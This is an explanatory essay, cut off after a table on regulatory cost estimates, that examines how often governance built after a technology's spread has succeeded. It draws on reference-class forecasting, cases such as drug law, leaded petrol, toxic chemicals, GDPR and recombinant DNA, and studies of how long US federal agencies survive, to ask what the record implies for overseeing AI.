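# How often governance built after a technology's rollout succeeds, and what the record implies for AI

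## What a success rate for governance measures

Post-deployment governance means the rules, public bodies and oversight practices that people set up after a technology is in general use. "Post-deployment" here refers to when the institution was created. In engineering, it usually refers to monitoring a product once customers have it, as when a drug company tracks side effects after a launch. A licensing law passed twenty years into a technology's spread therefore counts as post-deployment governance, even if it only screens new products before sale, while years of monitoring by a regulator that existed before the launch do not. An institution is any lasting body or set of rules with authority over others' conduct, such as an agency, a treaty or a company's oversight board.

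Many plans for AI assume that legislatures, regulators and firms can build or repair oversight once the systems are in wide use. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends partly on how often such efforts have worked before. That frequency is a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which a stated outcome occurred. The cases chosen as comparable are the reference class. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which cases are comparable and which outcome to count.

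### Inside and outside views

This way of forecasting relies on a distinction between the inside view and the outside view, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Forecasters who take the inside view study the plan, imagine how it will unfold and predict from there. To take the outside view, they set the plan's details aside and look at how similar ventures turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

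*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the standard illustration, which comes from Kahneman's experience. Kahneman had joined a team of academics and teachers writing a new high-school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the guesses ran from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had given up, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated their own team as slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

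Eight years falls within the expert's range, but in McKinsey Quarterly Kahneman called that accuracy a fluke. He claimed only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. In his account, the forecaster starts from that baseline and then adjusts for the particulars of the case, as one would raise a guess at a woman's height on learning that her son plays center for his school basketball team.

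Flyvbjerg, a planning researcher, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, works out how their outcomes were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. For British road building, Flyvbjerg used 172 completed projects. Cost overruns were at most 10% in 40% of them and at most 32% in 80%. A planner who will accept a one-in-five risk of going over budget therefore adds 32% to the estimate, raising a £100 million estimate to £132 million. Flyvbjerg allows a smaller addition only if the planners have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their predecessors did.

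The method corrects for honest optimism. It can also correct for what Flyvbjerg calls strategic misrepresentation, in which promoters deliberately overstate benefits and understate costs to win approval, although such promoters have little wish to use it. Both problems plausibly affect governance, because the sponsor of a bill or a firm announcing a pledge has reasons to expect success and further reasons to predict it publicly.

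However, institutions are much harder to handle this way than roads, where the gap between the budget and the final bill is a single number. Even for construction, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes choosing a reference class as "both art and science" and collecting valid data as the hardest part. Flyvbjerg adds that good comparisons are scarcer for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record. His caveat applies to AI only in part, because founding an agency or signing a treaty is familiar even when the technology is new.

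The wiki entry *Inside Outside View* notes that the meaning of "outside view" has expanded beyond reference classes. A forecast from a reference class has the advantage that other people can look up the cases and check the count.

### Four stages and a formula

The team finished the Israeli curriculum, but almost nobody used it, so whether the project succeeded depends on whether we judge it by completion or by effect. This ambiguity, which doesn't arise with cost overruns, is worse for laws and agencies because more steps lie between the decision and the result.

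Researchers took a while to see this. The earliest students of policy implementation assumed that a policy would more or less carry itself out once the authorities had proclaimed it, according to Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*. A second generation of detailed case studies demolished the assumption. It makes sense, then, to follow an attempt at governance through four stages:

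- adoption: a legislature, a group of states or a firm makes the rule;
- establishment: a working body exists, with the staff and powers to apply it;
- compliance: the governed obey;
- effect: the outcome that the rule was meant to change does change.

The chance of getting through all four is a product:

P(success) = P(adopted) × P(established, if adopted) × P(obeyed, if established) × P(effective, if obeyed)

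The numbers in this example are invented and serve only to show the arithmetic.

| Stage | Share that passes (invented) | Left out of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 0.8 | 80 |
| Establishment, if adopted | 0.7 | 56 |
| Compliance, if established | 0.5 | 28 |
| Effect, if obeyed | 0.5 | 14 |

Multiplying the success rates of the four stages gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.14, so only 14 attempts in 100 have the intended effect, even though no stage has a rate below 50%. Someone could accurately report the success rate of these attempts as 80%, 50% or 14%, depending on what they count. 80% is the share of attempts that lead to a law, 50% is the share of obeyed rules that have the intended effect, and 14% is the share of all attempts that do.

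Multiplying probabilities in this way has drawn criticism before. The political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky modelled a public programme as a chain of approvals and concluded that success should be rare. Suppose a programme needs twenty approvals, each 95% likely and independent of the others. It gets all twenty only about 36% of the time. If the sponsors can ask a second time after each refusal, at the same odds, the figure rises to about 95%, so a small change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion. Alexander (1989) made a similar criticism of the original model in *Improbable Implementation*, arguing that its result depended on its assumptions and computations and that its probabilities had no empirical basis.

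The four-stage formula answers only part of the criticism. Its stages need not be independent, because each factor after the first is conditional, meaning that it counts only cases that passed the previous stage. But each factor still has to be estimated from real cases of the right kind. The third factor, for example, is the share of rules people obey among those with a working enforcement body, not among all rules.

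The last two factors also need care, because compliance and effect diverge more often than one might expect. In *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, Raustiala (2000) defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a rule, and effectiveness as the desired change in behaviour that the rule causes. He reports that for most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, though evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. The quotas changed almost nothing, which is the kind of failure the fourth factor is meant to capture.

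A demanding rule can also improve outcomes when most of its targets fall short of it. The formula misses these cases because it gives only the chance of passing every stage in order. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the standards of the US Clean Air Act, yet its days above the federal ozone limit fell from as many as 180 a year in the late 1980s to an estimated total of under 60 in 1999. Raustiala grants that other causes may have contributed but thinks the Act did appreciable good. In the invented example, 28 attempts reached a working body and then failed at compliance. If a quarter of those still improved the outcome, the number of effective attempts would rise by 7, from 14 to 21.

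Raustiala's definition of effectiveness requires only a change in behaviour, because so many other factors affect the underlying problem. The fourth stage requires a change in the intended outcome. A speed limit that slows traffic is effective in his sense, but if the aim was to reduce deaths, the fourth stage also requires evidence that deaths fell.

### Why one institution can earn opposite verdicts

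Saying that a rule had an effect means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes directly. Sometimes a natural experiment comes close. Montana temporarily replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, and Raustiala reports that the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2% to 5% in the opening months. The old limit had apparently made little difference to most drivers but a large difference to a few. The comparison is still imperfect, because most of the fast drivers came from other states and the missing limit may have attracted them.

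Compliance rates can be misleading without a counterfactual. Several former Soviet states complied perfectly with environmental treaties in the 1990s because their economies had collapsed and their factories were emitting less. The rate also depends on what counts as compliance. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports that nine of the 36 countries that took full part in the Protocol's first round of greenhouse-gas targets emitted more than they had promised. Those nine made up the difference through the treaty's flexibility mechanisms, which let countries count emission units from elsewhere. The compliance rate is therefore 75% on domestic emissions alone and 100% under the treaty's own rules.

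The 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions shows how much verdicts on a single agreement can differ. Each party promised to cut emissions by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993 (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2007, *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?*). The protocol came into force in September 1987, so an observer assessing it at the end of 1986 would have recorded adoption but no establishment. Most parties reported reaching the target, so an observer in 1993 who looked only at the stated aim would have judged the protocol favorably.

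Researchers disagree about how much the protocol cut emissions compared with what would have happened without it. Aakvik and Tjøtta compared yearly changes in emissions in countries that did and did not ratify, before and after the agreement, and their working paper put the effect at about 3% a year. According to Isaksen's *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?* (2018), the later published version found a small and statistically insignificant effect, and most other recent studies had found none. Isaksen instead compared each ratifying country with a "synthetic" twin, a mix of non-ratifying countries weighted to match its emissions path before the agreement. Counting from 1980, the protocol's baseline year, she found that emissions were 23% lower than the twins' after five years and 22% lower after ten, but the effect was small and insignificant when she counted from 1987,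 the year the protocol entered into force.

The verdict therefore depends on whether the 1985 agreement gets credit for emission cuts made in the early 1980s. Isaksen prefers the earlier date because governments had already signed a framework convention on air pollution in 1979 and may have begun cutting in anticipation of binding targets. She acknowledges that some countries may instead have been readier to ratify because their emissions were already falling. Matching countries on past emission trends makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a country can have reasons to cut that do not yet show in its emissions. The 1980 figure is also better read as an estimate for the whole process that began with the convention than for the 1985 text alone.

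Whether a measure counts as a success also depends on when it is assessed. For the sister protocol on nitrogen oxides, signed in Sofia in 1988, Isaksen finds emissions 11% below the counterfactual after five years and 18% after ten. If success required a 15% reduction, the protocol would have failed at five years but succeeded at ten. A success rate is nearly impossible to interpret unless the reader knows the stage, deadline and point of comparison behind it.

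### The attempts that nobody counts

Selection bias is the distortion that results when the cases counted differ systematically from those left out. Suppose a researcher takes the 20 safety agencies in a government's current directory and finds that 10 of them do their job, for an apparent success rate of 50%. But legislators had proposed 50 such agencies, and the other 30 never got out of committee, never received a budget, or closed. Including them lowers the rate to 20%.

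Bias can also make government look worse than it is. A tally of the case studies Najam describes would do this, because they were written to explain implementation failure. Ratification also complicates the measure, because states choose which treaties to join, and those that join may be the ones that find the terms easy.

Calculating a success rate requires a complete denominator, meaning a list of every attempt, including the abandoned ones. No such list is known for technology governance, though one may exist. The existing research tends to consist of case studies. Vermeer's *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024) examines nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and identifies themes such as the need for consensus on norms. RAND's *Oversight of emerging science and technology* (2019) also looks for common lessons, using historical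 and current cases from several countries. Such studies can show how oversight succeeds or fails, but not how often, because they use cases chosen for their lessons.

Data on AI rules have a related gap. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a forum post, argues that observers count "governance inputs" and neglect outcomes. It proposes measures such as how quickly investigations proceed, whether staffing is adequate, and how many incidents occur per hour of use. Only the incident rate is relevant to the fourth stage, though the other measures would help show whether a working body exists.

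The evidence therefore has to come from several partial records, on regulators, treaties, state-building, industry programmes and firms' own oversight bodies. Each record starts counting at a different point. A database of signed treaties omits negotiations that collapsed, so it cannot supply P(adopted), and a study of existing agencies leaves out those that never opened. Multiplying factors taken from different records would therefore not give the success rate for any real set of cases. How much weight each record deserves for AI is a separate question.

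## How rules arrive after a technology is in use

Much of the evidence on governance after rollout comes from ordinary products such as medicines, fuels and industrial chemicals, which governments regulated after people had used them for years. Discussion of these cases usually starts with *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology policy. Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to change before anyone knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers call this the Collingridge dilemma.

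His own example was the car. Engineers could easily have altered its design in 1908, but they couldn't have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. By the time he wrote, the problems were easy to see and hard to fix. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the argument in steps:

1. People can try to control a technology early, by predicting its consequences, or late, by reacting to them.
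2. Early attempts fail because the predictions are unreliable.
3. Late attempts fail because the technology has become too rigid.
4. Therefore attempts at control fail.

The rigidity in step 3 is entrenchment, the growth of investment, habits and interests around a technology. Collingridge attributed it to interdependence, since other technologies come to rely on the entrenched one and have to change if it is replaced. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, gives more weight to politics, because the people who profit from a technology defend it.

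The conclusion in step 4 is false if taken literally. The same article reviews about forty years of risk management and finds that the United States and other industrial democracies brought many environmental and safety risks under control, though regulation often lagged well behind. It also disputes step 2, because new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new factory process, for example, still burns fuel and leaves waste, whose effects chemists can predict. Croy similarly argues that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast those of the car.

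Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with his remedies. He wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes are easy to discover and reverse, and to keep alternatives available. Croy objects that this advice relies on the predictions Collingridge ruled out. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer who knows nothing about future errors can't tell how much to spend on it.

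That leaves the weaker claim that late control is slow and costly. We can test at least whether it is slow by comparing when a technology came into wide use, when someone first gave a credible warning, and when the first binding rule arrived. We also need to establish whether anything measurable changed after the rule.

### Medicines and the triggering disaster

Late regulation often follows the same sequence. A product spreads, evidence of harm appears, and the makers dispute it, sometimes for decades. Then a disaster makes the matter urgent, and the legislature passes a law that usually exempts products already on sale. American drug law fits this pattern more closely than most cases do.

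Americans were buying patent medicines in large quantities well before 1900. In 1905 the journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams exposed worthless and dangerous ones in *Collier's* magazine, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act the next year. The law covered adulteration and false labels, but a company could still sell a new drug without testing whether it was safe. Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, but it stalled for five years.

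In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. The company had dissolved it in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no power to act against a drug for being unsafe. It could seize this one because the name was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol. In June 1938 Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Drugs already sold under the 1906 law stayed exempt as long as their labels made the same claims.

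The second round of rules followed the harm done by thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors later linked it to severe limb defects, and it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Few were American, because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had repeatedly asked the company for more safety data and never cleared the drug. The near miss still revived a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been pushing after hearings on drug prices. The resulting amendments of October 1962 required proof that a drug is effective as well as safe.

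In both rounds, the disaster revived an existing bill, so the bill's contents owed as much to earlier campaigns as to the disaster. The 1962 requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with thalidomide. Thalidomide's problem was safety, and the FDA had used the 1938 Act to withhold its approval.

The amendments also required the FDA to apply the new test to drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. By 1984 it had found 2,225 of 3,443 such products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with the rest still pending. About 30% of the products had been on sale without good evidence that they did what their makers claimed. But the wider regime also slowed the introduction of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number introduced each year had fallen by more than half since the amendments, though the amendments may not account for all of the decline, because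 introductions had started falling before 1962.

### Leaded petrol, where the warning came first

The harm from lead in petrol was foreseeable by the time the additive went on sale in 1923, because people had known since Roman times that lead damages the nervous system. Collingridge used it as an example of a harm that nobody could have foreseen in 1908, which may be right for that year. In 1924 and 1925, more than a dozen workers died of lead poisoning at the American plants that made or handled the additive. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that many experts then warned of the likely effects on public health at a one-day hearing in 1925. A government committee decided the following year that it had no good grounds for a ban, and sales continued.

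The dispute lasted about half a century. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's designated spokesman, argued that ordinary exposure was harmless. His main opponent was Clair Patterson, a geochemist whose measurements indicated that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) reports that it took two years to put lead into petrol and about sixty to remove it.

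American regulators restricted leaded gasoline partly to protect catalytic converters, not in response to any single disaster. Carmakers were about to fit the converters to meet new limits on exhaust fumes, and lead ruins the platinum in them. According to a paper from the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worried that someone might invent a converter without platinum, which would have removed the reason for the rule, so it based the phase-down on health grounds as well. Companies challenged the rules up to the Supreme Court and lost. By then, Japan had regulated lead in gasoline too.

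The United States first limited lead in petrol in 1973, and leaded petrol for road cars disappeared there in 1996. Drivers of older cars could keep buying it for most of that time, much as makers of old medicines could keep selling them. Needleman and Gee date Europe's phase-out, under an international protocol, to 1998–2005.

The US phase-out of leaded petrol had an unusually good measured result. National health surveys found that average blood lead fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990. Manufacturers stopped using lead solder in food cans over the same years, so the phase-out doesn't explain the whole fall, but blood lead had tracked petrol lead closely in the late 1970s. The delay in acting also did harm. The Nation estimated that about 68 million young children in the US had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. The magazine assembled that figure from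 published reports, so it is better taken as an order of magnitude than as a count.

Ignorance explains little of this delay. Officials in 1925 had a plausible warning but no proof, and they let sales go ahead until someone could prove harm. They could instead have put the burden of proof on the sellers.

### Chemicals, personal data and what already exists

When a legislature regulates a technology, it has to decide what to do about products already in use. Exempting them wins over their makers and spares a new agency a backlog it could never clear, but it can also leave most of the problem outside the new law.

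The standard cautionary example is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, passed after American industry had been making synthetic chemicals in bulk for decades. PCBs, oily compounds used in electrical equipment, had been on sale since about 1930, and the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* notes that animal tests in 1937 could have served as a warning. The Act ordered a ban on making PCBs. For other chemicals, it required companies to notify the EPA before manufacturing new ones, but allowed roughly 62,000 already in commerce to stay there without any safety review.

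The EPA could restrict an existing chemical only if it showed an "unreasonable risk" and picked the least burdensome remedy. In 1989, after about ten years of preparation, it banned most asbestos products. Two years later a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban, largely because the agency hadn't shown that gentler measures would fail. By 2016 the EPA had used its powers to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals, counting PCBs. That count alone doesn't show how often the law failed, because most of the 62,000 existing chemicals may have been harmless. Asbestos is better evidence of failure, because almost nobody disputed that it causes cancer and the EPA still couldn't use the law to ban most products containing it.

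Congress adopted the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, but for forty years the Act changed little for most existing chemicals. Congress amended it in 2016, dropping the least-burdensome test and requiring the EPA to evaluate existing chemicals on a schedule. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, though it gave some users up to twelve years to stop. *Twelve late lessons* dates the first clear warnings about asbestos to 1898.

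The European Union adopted its first data protection directive in 1995, before most Europeans were online, so a binding rule preceded wide use, but the rule was weak. In 1997 the engineers who wrote the first standard for cookies, the small files that let websites recognise a returning visitor, saw that advertisers could use them to follow people from site to site. Under the standard, browsers were to block this by default, but the leading ones didn't, and a large industry grew up around tracking. National regulators had only weak penalties to use against it. When the British regulator fined Facebook in 2018, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of its users, the maximum fine under the old law was £500,000.

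The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Commission proposed in 2012, took effect in May 2018. It raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It covered data processing already under way, which companies had two years to bring into line before the regulation took effect. Regulators have since used their power to fine, most visibly in 2023, when Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

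Large fines show that an enforcement body is acting, but it is harder to establish whether companies now track people less. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 websites and found that their use of outside technology firms had fallen by about 15% a week after the GDPR took effect, but had returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. The study ends before the big fines, so it can't show whether companies track people less now, but it suggests that some early compliance was temporary.

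### How long the delays were

The table also includes recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms) and sodium nitrite in American bacon. Which warning counts as "credible" is partly a matter of judgement, and another historian could defend different years.

| Case | Wide use | Credible warning | Binding rule | Warning to rule | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines: proof of safety | before 1900 | 1905 | 1938 | 33 years | FDA kept thalidomide off general sale |
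| US medicines: proof of effectiveness | before 1900 | 1905 | 1962 | 57 years | about 30% of reviewed older products found ineffective |
| US leaded petrol | from the mid-1920s | 1925 | 1973 | 48 years | average blood lead down 78% by about 1990 |
| US industrial chemicals (PCBs) | from the 1930s | 1937 | 1976 | 39 years | manufacture ended; few other existing chemicals restricted by 2016 |
| EU online tracking | late 1990s | 1997 | 2018 (a weaker directive in 1995) | 21 years | 15% fewer outside firms per site, then a full rebound within the year |
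| US bacon (nitrite) | centuries ago | 1970s | 1978 | under 10 years | nearly all bacon free of confirmable nitrosamines within a year |
| US recombinant DNA | 1980s | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years | no known outbreak of the kind scientists feared |

Estimates of how long governments take to respond depend on the starting point. The 1938 Act came about eight months after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths, but 33 years after the *Collier's* articles. A forecaster who counts from the disaster will conclude that governments respond within a year or so, and will leave out the years in which a warning existed and nothing happened.

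The regulation of nitrites in bacon shows that late control needn't be slow. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, describe how meat producers had relied for centuries on nitrites, which prevent botulism, before scientists found that they can form nitrosamines, which cause cancer. A ban would have brought back the risk of botulism, so in 1978 the US Department of Agriculture lowered the permitted level and required producers to add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. It monitored the plants and helped those that didn't meet the requirements. The change was probably easy because the fix was cheap and producers could keep selling bacon. A centuries-old practice can avoid being deeply entrenched in Collingridge's sense if one step can be replaced without changing the rest.

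### Why famous cases can't supply an adoption rate

The widest collection of such histories is a pair of reports from the EU's European Environment Agency. The first, published in 2001, contains 14 case studies, including asbestos, PCBs and "mad cow" disease. Its concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, finds that effective action usually came years or decades after a problem was identified, and in some cases more than a century later.

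Many of these cases, like leaded petrol, only partly fit Collingridge's dilemma. Adequate information often existed long before decisive action, but the people in charge never received it or discounted it. Sometimes officials hadn't looked for it. British scientists identified mad cow disease in 1986, and the government relied on the supposed absence of transmission from cow to calf. Research to check this didn't begin until 1989, and it eventually found that such transmission does occur. Other cases were surprises, such as the damage to the ozone layer from the gases in fridges and spray cans, which nobody had suggested was possible before 1974.

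Counting how many of these case studies ended in regulation wouldn't give an adoption rate, because of selection bias. People usually write such case studies only after a hazard has become notorious, and governments tend to regulate notorious hazards. The European Environment Agency's second report, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), describes most of the cases in both volumes as "false negatives", meaning that warnings existed and nobody took preventive action.

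Suppose scientists issue 100 credible warnings (the numbers are invented). Governments act promptly on 20, which are soon forgotten, regulate another 30 late, after a scandal, and never regulate the other 50. Someone who read a book of famous scandals would see only the 30 late cases and conclude that regulation always comes, but after a long delay. In fact, governments regulated only half of the hazards, and 20 of those 50 rules were prompt. The book's average delay could be too long because it omits the prompt rules, or too short because it omits hazards that still have no rule. The seven rows in the table have the same selection bias.

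*Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how employers adopted the polygraph, or lie detector, even though an American judge had refused to admit its results as evidence in a 1922 murder trial. By 1983, employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for hiring purposes. Congress barred most private employers from using it in 1988, some 66 years after the trial, so the article's description of the device as having escaped democratic oversight is slightly too strong. No disaster such as a mass poisoning prompted the law, and few lists of late regulation include it.

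The 2013 report also tried to count mistakes in the other direction. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on a suspected risk and later science gave "high confidence", which they set at 67% or more, that the risk didn't exist. Four cases passed:

- the mass vaccination against swine flu in the US in 1976;
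- the 1977 warning label on the sweetener saccharin;
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation;
- the decision in 1971 to plant extra corn against a blight that never returned.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third remained unsettled. Most of the others either had never led to regulation or involved a trade-off between two dangers.

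The 88 cases are complaints, most of them from a handful of books and websites, and nobody knows how many precautionary rules drew no complaint, so four out of 88 is not a false-alarm rate for such rules. The definition of a false alarm also keeps the number down. An opinion piece on the Cambridge Network site objects that the study's confidence threshold is subjective, and that a scare without a regulation can never count. The second objection is weak, since the study was about regulation. The first is stronger, because every unsettled case counts as "not a false alarm", and some of those may yet turn out to be false alarms. The study does show that most of the examples critics had offered don't hold up as proven mistakes. It doesn't support the idea that regulators can act on every warning with little downside, and the swine flu programme, for example, caused some deaths.

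### Did early rules do better?

If delay is the problem, technologies that had rules before wide use should have turned out better. Recombinant DNA is the usual example. The biologists who developed the techniques in the early 1970s worried that modified microbes might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments. Vermeer quotes Berg's recollection that academic and industrial laboratories all observed the pause, though Berg was not a neutral witness. About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed to resume the work under containment rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned these rules into official guidelines in June 1976. The first medicine made this way, human insulin, didn't reach American patients until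 1982.

The guidelines bound only researchers with NIH money, and some towns wanted more regulation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, set up a review board that held public meetings twice a week through the autumn of 1976. In February 1977 the city passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal requirements. Issues in Science and Technology stresses that the scientists' own restraint was only a small part of this process. It adds that Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry, so in this case early local rules didn't drive the work away.

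The record is excellent on adoption, establishment and compliance, but it doesn't show whether the rules prevented harm. No outbreak of the feared kind is known, but the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years as evidence grew that the dangers were smaller than people had thought. If the microbes were never very dangerous, there would have been no such outbreak even without rules.

The problem was also easier. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists risks from scientific research among those that societies manage better than risks from technology already deployed. In 1975 the researchers formed a fairly small community, many depended on the same funder, and hardly anyone had a product to protect. Leaded petrol, by contrast, already had refineries and millions of cars built around it in 1973. Comparing the two cases is little help in judging the effect of timing, because almost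 everything else differs as well.

A later case from the same field suggests that acting early isn't enough. Soon after a more precise gene-editing tool appeared around 2013, scientists called for a halt to editing human embryos to start pregnancies. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies, in breach of Chinese ministry regulations, and a court later sentenced the scientist to three years in prison. Vermeer counts this as a failure of governance, partly because other researchers had known about the work and hadn't stopped it.

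Thalidomide allows a fairer comparison, because countries with different rules dealt with the same drug. West Germany didn't require officials to review a drug's safety before sale, and thousands of babies there were born with the characteristic injuries. The United States did require a review, and fewer than twenty American cases are known, mostly from samples the company had given to doctors. Canada complicates the comparison, because it also required companies to submit safety data but still allowed thalidomide on the market in 1961. The persistence of Frances Kelsey, the American reviewer, evidently mattered as well as the law. But she could hold the drug back only because of a statute passed decades after medicines came into wide use and more than twenty years before the company applied to sell thalidomide.

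## Whether new regulators last and change outcomes

The agency and the statute behind Frances Kelsey's decision had both lasted for decades, but many public bodies close much sooner. The United States keeps unusually complete records of its federal agencies, so researchers can count how many have closed. These counts are among the few base rates for the establishment stage.

### How long agencies last

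Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal*, concluded that government agencies are generally quite durable, though not immortal. He listed 175 organisations that existed within the executive departments in 1923, and 27 of them, about 15%, had gone by 1973.

A later count, in Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), had a very different result. Lewis followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, using the government's manual, which lists the agencies abolished since 1933. By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 (59%) had ended, although the article gives the share as 62%.

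Much of the gap comes from how Kaufman drew his sample. He compared two snapshots, so an agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 appears in neither. Many agencies in his first snapshot had already survived their early years, which are risky. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed the newer data without the agencies that Congress or the president had meant to be temporary. They still found that 227 of 398, or 57%, had ended. The risk of closure started low, peaked at about the fifth year and then mostly declined.

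Carpenter and Lewis explain this pattern by how politicians learn. Closing an agency is expensive and hard to reverse, and news of failure arrives only occasionally, so politicians wait until they have seen enough bad news to justify the cost. The same reasoning predicts that budget deficits should protect agencies, because closing one costs money in the short run even if it saves money later. The data fit that prediction too, although people usually assume that tight budgets lead to closures. Two quiet years are therefore little evidence that a new regulator will last.

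Elections strongly affect whether agencies survive. In Lewis's estimates, an agency was about 67% more likely to close in a given year if the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The annual risk roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress, and more than tripled when full control had passed from one party to the other.

An agency's design also affects whether it lasts. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis, 2004) estimated the chance that an agency would survive for fifty years, holding its other recorded characteristics constant.

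| Characteristic | Survival with it | Survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory function | about 48% | about 25% |
| Exemption from normal White House budget review | close to 60% | about 20% |
| Fixed terms for its leaders | about 35% | about 25% |

Agencies that Congress created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to last fifty years than those created by executive action. Agencies whose leaders had to come from both parties were more than twice as likely to last as those without that rule. Single-headed agencies were about three times as likely to reach fifty years as commissions without protections such as fixed terms.

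These fifty-year figures are mostly projections, since the data span only 52 years and few agencies could have reached that age. Some of the apparent effect of the protections may also come from political support, because a regulator with strong support in Congress is more likely to receive fixed terms and more likely to survive even without them. Lewis controlled for an agency's type of work and the politics when it was created, but he had no direct measure of support among the groups it served.

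It is also unclear how far the American results apply elsewhere. O'Leary (2015) studied the list of British public bodies that a new coalition government marked for abolition or merger in 2010. Advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be on the list, while political turnover was not a significant factor.

### Why survival is not success

When an agency closes, its work usually continues. In 1995 Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it lost its name, its place in government and some of its functions, even if its staff carried on elsewhere. The 59% figure therefore overstates how often the United States stopped regulating something.

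An agency's survival can also overstate its success. The EPA stayed open throughout the forty years in which it could barely restrict existing chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act. An agency can also lose staff while it stays open. Vanderbilt University (2017) reported that staff turnover, normally 6.2% a year across the federal government, rose to 6.6% after an election in agencies whose political leaning differed from the new president's. That is a small change on average, though it would matter more if experienced staff were the ones leaving.

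An agency's survival may not be even indirect evidence of good work, because governments don't seem to reliably close agencies that fail. Among Britain's executive agencies between 1989 and 2012, those that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and new agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced.

### Predicted and realised results

One can test whether regulation works by comparing the results of rules already in force with what the regulator predicted. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) did this in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules, most of them from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). They called a prediction accurate if the later estimate was within 25% of it or within the regulator's stated error range.

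| Prediction | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

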